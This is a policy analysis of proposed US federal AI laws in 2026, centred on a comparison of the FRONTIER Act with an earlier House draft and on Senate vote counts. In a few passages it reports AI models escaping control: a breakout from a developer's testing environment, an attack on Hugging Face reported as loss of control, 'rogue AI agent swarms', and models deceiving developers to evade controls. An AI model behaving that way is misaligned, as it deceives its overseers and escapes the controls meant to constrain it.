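| Bill included in the Blackburn draft | Subject | Republican | Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act | Social media and minors | Marsha Blackburn | Richard Blumenthal |
| GUARD Act | Chatbots and minors | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department testing | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal |
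| AI LEAD Act | Product liability | Josh Hawley | Dick Durbin |
| NO FAKES Act | Digital replicas | Marsha Blackburn | Chris Coons |
| TRAIN Act | Access to training records | Marsha Blackburn | Peter Welch |
| COPIED Act | Information on a work's origin | Marsha Blackburn | Maria Cantwell |

Sponsoring parts of the package does not mean that these five Democrats endorse all of it. Coons, for example, could support rights over digital replicas without wanting yearly audits of AI systems for political bias. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a separate vote on their testing bill. They cited attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Their request suggests that the draft's contents have a better chance of passing separately than as one package of 17 titles.

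Blackburn's April list of supporters outside Congress names 22 organizations and a former FBI agent. Ten of the organizations represent writers, musicians, publishers, film studios or other owners of creative work, who would benefit from her rule against training AI on their work without permission. The list also includes conservative and family groups, parents who have lost children to online harms, and four groups that work on AI policy or safety, but no AI developers.

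Support on the list ranges from full endorsement to polite acknowledgment, so not everyone named is a committed ally. Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, wants Congress to pass the bill. The Motion Picture Association "appreciates" Blackburn's commitment and looks forward to working with her. The Alliance for Secure AI calls several provisions a "strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation".

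ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI both appear on Blackburn's list, although both opposed the override in the June draft. Their positions are consistent because her March text would leave the three state frontier laws in force and add federal testing and liability. Davis praises the same text for nearly the opposite reason, presenting it as a way to "end the 50-state patchwork" and override state laws that he considers unlawful. Both sides can support the March text only while its effect on state law remains vague or modest. Blackburn could lose the support of some of the safety groups with the version she previewed in June, which would stop states from legislating on the subjects it covered.

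The draft has critics on the right too. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors technological progress, called it a disaster in the title of its review.

Blackburn's biggest Republican obstacle may be Ted Cruz of Texas. Axios reported in March that any plan would need his support because he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Blackburn's office had sent him the draft before its release, but his view of it was unclear. Cruz led the push for the 2025 moratorium, and in the last days of that effort he and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five. The AFL-CIO (2025) told senators that this compromise was "dangerously worse than the original version". Blackburn then abandoned the deal and co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium by a vote of 99 to 1.

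Cruz and Blackburn also disagree about policy. Cruz's own AI bill, the SANDBOX Act of September 2025, would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules, while Blackburn's draft would add many such rules. Blackburn was also running for governor of Tennessee in 2026, and winning would take her out of the Senate. Cruz will lose his chairmanship in January 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate's committees, but he could still help block or pass a bill.

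### The White House Framework and the GUARDRAILS Act

The White House Framework has the strongest backing from people who could schedule votes in 2026. In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and three committee chairs called it a "roadmap" that would give innovators "much-needed certainty". The chairs were Brett Guthrie of Energy and Commerce, Jim Jordan of Judiciary and Brian Babin of Science, Space, and Technology, whose committees cover most of what a national AI bill would contain. The Framework has no bill text, so they could promise to work "across the aisle" without committing the House to any particular wording.

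Disagreements appeared within a week. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republican members disagreed about how AI affects voters and children, and that people at an Axios conference in Washington complained that the section on copyright was unclear. Blackburn had praised the Framework and said her bill would carry it out, even though the two conflict on copyright. Such allies can agree on a general document until someone has to write a clause that favors one of them.

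Some House Democrats rejected the White House's approach on the day the Framework appeared by introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, which is meant to ensure that states can keep passing AI safeguards. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes a sponsor of the bill, Don Beyer of Virginia, accusing the White House of trying to "kill state AI laws" without setting even minimally acceptable federal rules.

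Beyer said states must keep their powers "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development, deployment, and use". Lieu, commenting on the same dispute, said Congress had a responsibility to establish a national framework and that Trump could not make law by executive order. Both seem to leave room for some preemption after Congress has adopted strong federal rules, but Lieu did not consider the rules in the June draft strong enough.

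The GUARDRAILS Act would settle the immediate dispute in the states' favor, but it offers nothing to Republicans who want uniform rules. It is therefore more useful as a statement of the Democratic position than as the basis for a compromise.

### The vote arithmetic

Six House members backed the June draft. To pass the House, a bill needs a majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. In practice, the Speaker must first agree to bring it to the floor, unless 218 members sign a discharge petition to force a vote.

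A preemption bill is harder to pass in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026, so they needed at least seven Democrats even if no Republican defected. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that a federal override will require a bipartisan compromise, whatever the president and the courts do.

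Republicans tried to avoid this limit in 2025 by putting the moratorium into a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. In principle they needed no Democratic votes, but they failed because their own members were divided. From January 2027 they will need some Democratic votes even for reconciliation, because they will no longer have a majority in either chamber.

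*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections. According to a letter of 19 November from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), Democrats could hold "as many as 56 seats" in the Senate, which would leave Republicans with 44. Even if every Republican supported a broad override, it would need 16 Democrats, more than a quarter of the party's senators, to reach 60 votes. A safety bill with no override would need only four Republicans if all 56 Democrats supported it, and Hawley, who has written several AI bills with Democrats, might be one of them.

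Senate Democrats are already discussing what such a bill should contain. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, proposes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create. The evaluations resemble the audits in the June draft, and the liability proposal resembles Blackburn's product liability title. In a letter, Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, calls for the next leader to have a plan on "day one" that supports outside evaluation and reduces cyber and biological risks. He also asks the party to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without human control. He doesn't mention preemption in the letter, although Colorado's AI law has been one of its main targets.

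Democrats would therefore have less reason than before to accept a broad override of state laws in return for safety rules. But Trump could still veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need 11 Republicans to override a veto, instead of the four needed to end a filibuster. If Trump refused to sign new safety rules without a national standard, a limited override of state laws might be the smallest concession that would get his signature.

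## What became of the proposals in Congress, and how does the FRONTIER Act differ?

Congress had enacted none of the three proposals by early December 2026. The frontier-safety part of the June draft became H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which the same six House members introduced on 23 July. The bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft but would do so permanently, and it would let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model.

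The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is 74 pages long, compared with 269 for the June draft. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Rules on developing any AI model | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Length of the override | Three years | No end date |
| Release and incident reports | Frontier developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue | All frontier developers |
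| Safety plan | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Licensed auditors | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary |
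| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Federal office | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new under secretary, with no budget authorized |

### A narrower override with no end date

Under Section 9, no state could "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what they disclose about catastrophic risk, how outsiders audit their handling of it, and how developers report safety incidents to governments.

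The change would preserve several state laws. California's AB 2013 would survive because the bill covers disclosures about training data only if they relate to catastrophic risk. Colorado's duties on companies that build decision-making tools would also survive, because the bill does not count discrimination as a catastrophic risk. A state could also require a hospital to check a model for racial bias before using it, which the June draft would have prevented.

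The bill expressly protects state laws on harm to minors from AI. A state could therefore require a lab to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm before releasing it to teenagers. The June draft would probably have blocked such a rule. Other exceptions cover a state's own use of AI, generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI.

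The three state frontier laws would still lose their central duties. New York's ownership filings would become more vulnerable because the bill's definition of auditing includes some registration requirements. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 would probably survive because they concern employees' disclosures rather than the company's conduct.

However, even this is uncertain because the bill doesn't define "new". If the word means created after the federal act, states could keep enforcing SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, and the override would block only later additions. If it means any duty beyond the federal ones, those laws would lose whatever makes them stricter. The sponsors say they want a "uniform national standard", which fits the second meaning better. They could settle the question by defining the word or deleting it.

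Section 9 may also fail to preempt a kind of state law its sponsors meant to cover, a ban on releasing models likely to cause mass casualties. All three subjects concern information (what a lab publishes, what outsiders check and what the lab reports), and such a ban would require none of these. Read literally, the bill would leave the ban in force, even though a ban would burden developers far more than a reporting deadline. To challenge it, a developer would have to argue implied preemption, on the ground that the federal standard allows the release of a model whose benefits outweigh its risks.

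The clause may be too broad on another point. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that drafting problems could extend the override to laws on AI safety for patients and consumers. The text partly supports this, because the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic risk. It might override a state rule requiring developers of diagnostic software to report missed tumors. The state could require hospitals to report them instead, but a hospital sees only its own errors, while the developer may hear about errors at hundreds of hospitals. A few words limiting this part to catastrophic risk, like those in the parts on disclosure and auditing, would solve the problem.

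The sponsors also removed the three-year sunset. Its removal would help companies and auditors plan ahead, but ARI objects that the bill would permanently restrict what states can do.

ARI's complaint about timing is stronger still. The override would start on the day of enactment. Safety plans and basic audits would follow a year later, but the largest developers would not have to hire an auditor for the most demanding audits until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for new clients. If the first license came in January 2028, that duty would begin in January 2029.

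Under the June draft, developers might have had to hire licensed auditors before any existed. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem. It would require the department to write licensing rules within 180 days but sets no deadline for granting a license, so the department could postpone the audits indefinitely by licensing nobody. The sponsors could amend the bill to delay its override of state laws until the first licensed audits begin, or to suspend the override if none have begun after two years.

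### Three sizes of developer

Every developer that has trained a frontier model would have to publish a report with each release and tell the government about serious incidents. The bill drops the June draft's $50 million revenue floor, which addresses one criticism of that draft.

The heavier duties depend on both revenue and spending on AI over the previous 36 months. A university with $2 billion in yearly income that trained one frontier model would no longer need a safety plan unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI. Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded lab, would have to report incidents if it had trained a frontier model, but it still wouldn't need a safety plan, however much it spent, because it has no revenue.

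The FRONTIER Act would require fewer companies to undergo licensed audits than the June draft would have. Suppose a lab earns $700 million and spends $2.5 billion on AI each year. The June draft would have required licensed audits of the lab every six months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would fall far below the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, so it would need only a safety plan and a yearly check that it was following the plan. Representative Scott Franklin defends this approach in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), saying it focuses on a "handful of companies" and spares smaller ones red tape.

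The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, as the LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also notes. This limit makes little sense for computing power. The bill tells officials to take account of more efficient algorithms, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became dangerous in 2029, officials could not lower the threshold to cover it.

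### What auditors would check

The yearly compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. An outside firm would check whether the developer had followed its own safety plan. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The firm would not need a federal license and would not get the near-total immunity from lawsuits that licensed auditors would keep.

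A licensed auditor would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough, including those on models used only inside the company. The auditor would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required more frequent reports. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model.

The public would learn more than under the June draft, which provided only for industry-wide summaries. Developers would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days. A state attorney general who thought a company had redacted too much could ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions.

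The test for adequate safeguards still weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. But the bill drops the June draft's separate assessments for three kinds of risk, so a developer would find it harder to count the same benefits three times. Like state laws, it also requires a catastrophe to come from a "single incident", so many small frauds might no longer count together as a catastrophe.

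ARI objects that AI companies would perform this cost-benefit analysis themselves before a release, even though they have a strong incentive to release risky models. The auditor would give its opinion on its own schedule, possibly months after the release. Requiring the largest developers to have a current favorable opinion before releasing a more capable model would address this objection, but it would come close to the licensing system the White House has rejected.

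Two smaller problems from June remain. Companies could change their safety plans before explaining the changes, and the smallest developers could omit catastrophic risk from their release reports.

### Faster and more precise incident reports

The 72-hour deadline would match New York's and Illinois's. The 72 hours would start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. If lives are in immediate danger, the developer would still have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

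The FRONTIER Act also defines an incident better. It drops the June draft's overly broad category of failed safeguards. It adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Stolen weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt.

OpenAI would therefore have had three days to report the July attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control. Representative Erin Houchin cited a breakout from a developer's testing environment that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, such incidents would be only partly disclosed. The developer's report would be confidential and the government would not publish an account of the individual case, but Congress would get anonymized yearly summaries.

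Large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. California and New York already require such summaries, but the June draft did not.

### The power to halt a model

The biggest addition is section 8, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Bullock had criticized the June draft for lacking a clear enforcement power, and ARI credits the sponsors for adding this one.

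Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on a developer on 1 March 2029. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time.

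The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. It could not challenge that order in court until a final order followed, except by arguing that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose its main product for about six weeks before a judge could consider whether the facts justified the order. This is harsh but defensible if someone is using a model to help build a biological weapon, and much less defensible if a Secretary uses the power against a company the administration dislikes.

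The definition of "imminent" makes such misuse easier. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A model could therefore pose a "present" risk of a disaster that might happen in ten years. Requiring the disaster itself to be likely soon would match the word's ordinary meaning.

A licensed auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not be required to act. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could face up to ten years in prison.

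Section 8 would also limit the federal government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have prevented the administration from using export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, depending on the reason it gave. A future administration could try to avoid the limit by citing a foreign rival's military gains instead of catastrophic risk. The two reasons overlap, so a court would probably have to decide which one motivated the action.

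### Enforcement and the missing parts

State attorneys general would have roughly the same enforcement role as in June. They would still have to opt in under federal regulations. The bill provides only that the department "may" write those regulations, so a hostile department could keep the states out by not writing any.

Unlike the June draft, the bill would fine developers that miss the deadline for answering an auditor's urgent warning, but it still would not fine them for ignoring the auditor's advice. The list of finable violations omits the duty to keep audit records and includes a clause about state attorneys general that no developer could violate, apparently because a cross-reference uses the wrong letter.

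A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the auditors. CAISI had those jobs in the June draft, but the bill doesn't mention it. The bill also authorizes no money for the under secretary's office, although large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of their registration. The LessWrong essay predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". Congress could fund the office separately, but the whole audit system would depend on that funding.

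The sponsors also left out the June draft's whistleblower section. Under the bill, anyone could report an incident to the government confidentially, but an engineer fired for doing so would need another law to protect her. The omission is strange because the bill relies heavily on companies' own disclosures and sponsors from both parties had supported the June version. The bill also lacks the draft's provisions on jobs, open-source security and research. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it covers only one part of the June draft.

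### A warmer reception

The six members' support became firmer. The June draft named only Obernolte and Trahan as sponsors, but all six sponsored the July bill. Scott Peters said he had backed the first draft to get a better one, and now praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but said Congress needed something that could pass and be signed.

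Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the June draft, now supports the bill. Trahan said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that her office had worked with the group to address its concerns, and called the result the strongest frontier AI safety legislation "ever introduced". That claim is debatable, because the testing bill in Blackburn's package would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day and let the government demand a model's weights, though it has no equivalent of the emergency orders.

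The bill's flexibility appeals to some people who usually distrust regulation. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising frontier AI proposal so far because it licenses auditors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, similarly argues in a collection of supporters' statements from Capitol Releases that a competitive market of auditors can keep up with the technology. Both arguments depend on a regulator that can recognize a bad auditor, which may be hard for an unfunded office.

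TechNet, an industry trade group, welcomed the "continued evolution of the conversation" and promised to keep talking to the sponsors, but did not endorse the bill. The White House seems to have taken no public position. On 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no House Democrats as sponsors beyond the three who had sponsored the bill from the start.

### Where each proposal stood in December 2026

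The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on the day it was introduced. LegiScan showed no further action by 9 September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was apparently not among them, and there is no sign that either committee voted on it later in the fall.

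Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the Great American AI Act as a single bill. Obernolte had planned to divide it among several committees, but the FRONTIER Act is the only part known to have become a separate bill. Blackburn does not appear to have introduced either the March version of her package or the one she previewed in June. Many of the bills in her package already existed and could advance without it.

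No member of Congress appears to have turned the White House Framework as a whole into bill text, despite House Republican leaders' promise in March. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. On 16 September the House passed one that matches a recommendation in the Framework. According to the Associated Press, it would make state utility regulators consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need. It would not override state AI laws.

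Supporters of preemption have also failed to attach it to bills that Congress has to pass. In December 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise announced that the annual defense bill would not include it, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. No similar attempt has become public in 2026, but Congress often finishes the defense bill in December, so a late attempt remains possible.

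The administration continued to act without Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law could override a law like Colorado's original AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A final statement would express only the commission's view, and courts would decide whether it was right.

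The most important change came after the election, when Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that the summary, published on 19 November, calls for "floor preemption", meaning the act would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave more protective ones in place. This would reverse the July bill's approach and give the AFL-CIO and many state legislators much of what they had demanded. It is unclear whether Obernolte agrees.

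A floor would be simple to apply to some rules. A state deadline of 48 hours for incident reports would clearly be more protective than the federal 72. The comparison is harder when a state law is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. A state might require audits only once a year but give its auditors the power to block a release. California's SB 53 has a slower reporting deadline than the July bill but protects whistleblowers, which the bill doesn't. A court that judged SB 53 as a whole might reach a different result from one that judged each duty separately, so the sponsors would need to specify which method to use.

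Companies would also lose much of the uniformity the July bill offered, because they would have to follow the strictest state rule on every subject. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, is still arguing for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as will every other bill that has not become law. Its sponsors would then have to introduce a new version in a House with a Democratic majority. The new bill would probably go to the same two committees, under Democratic chairs.
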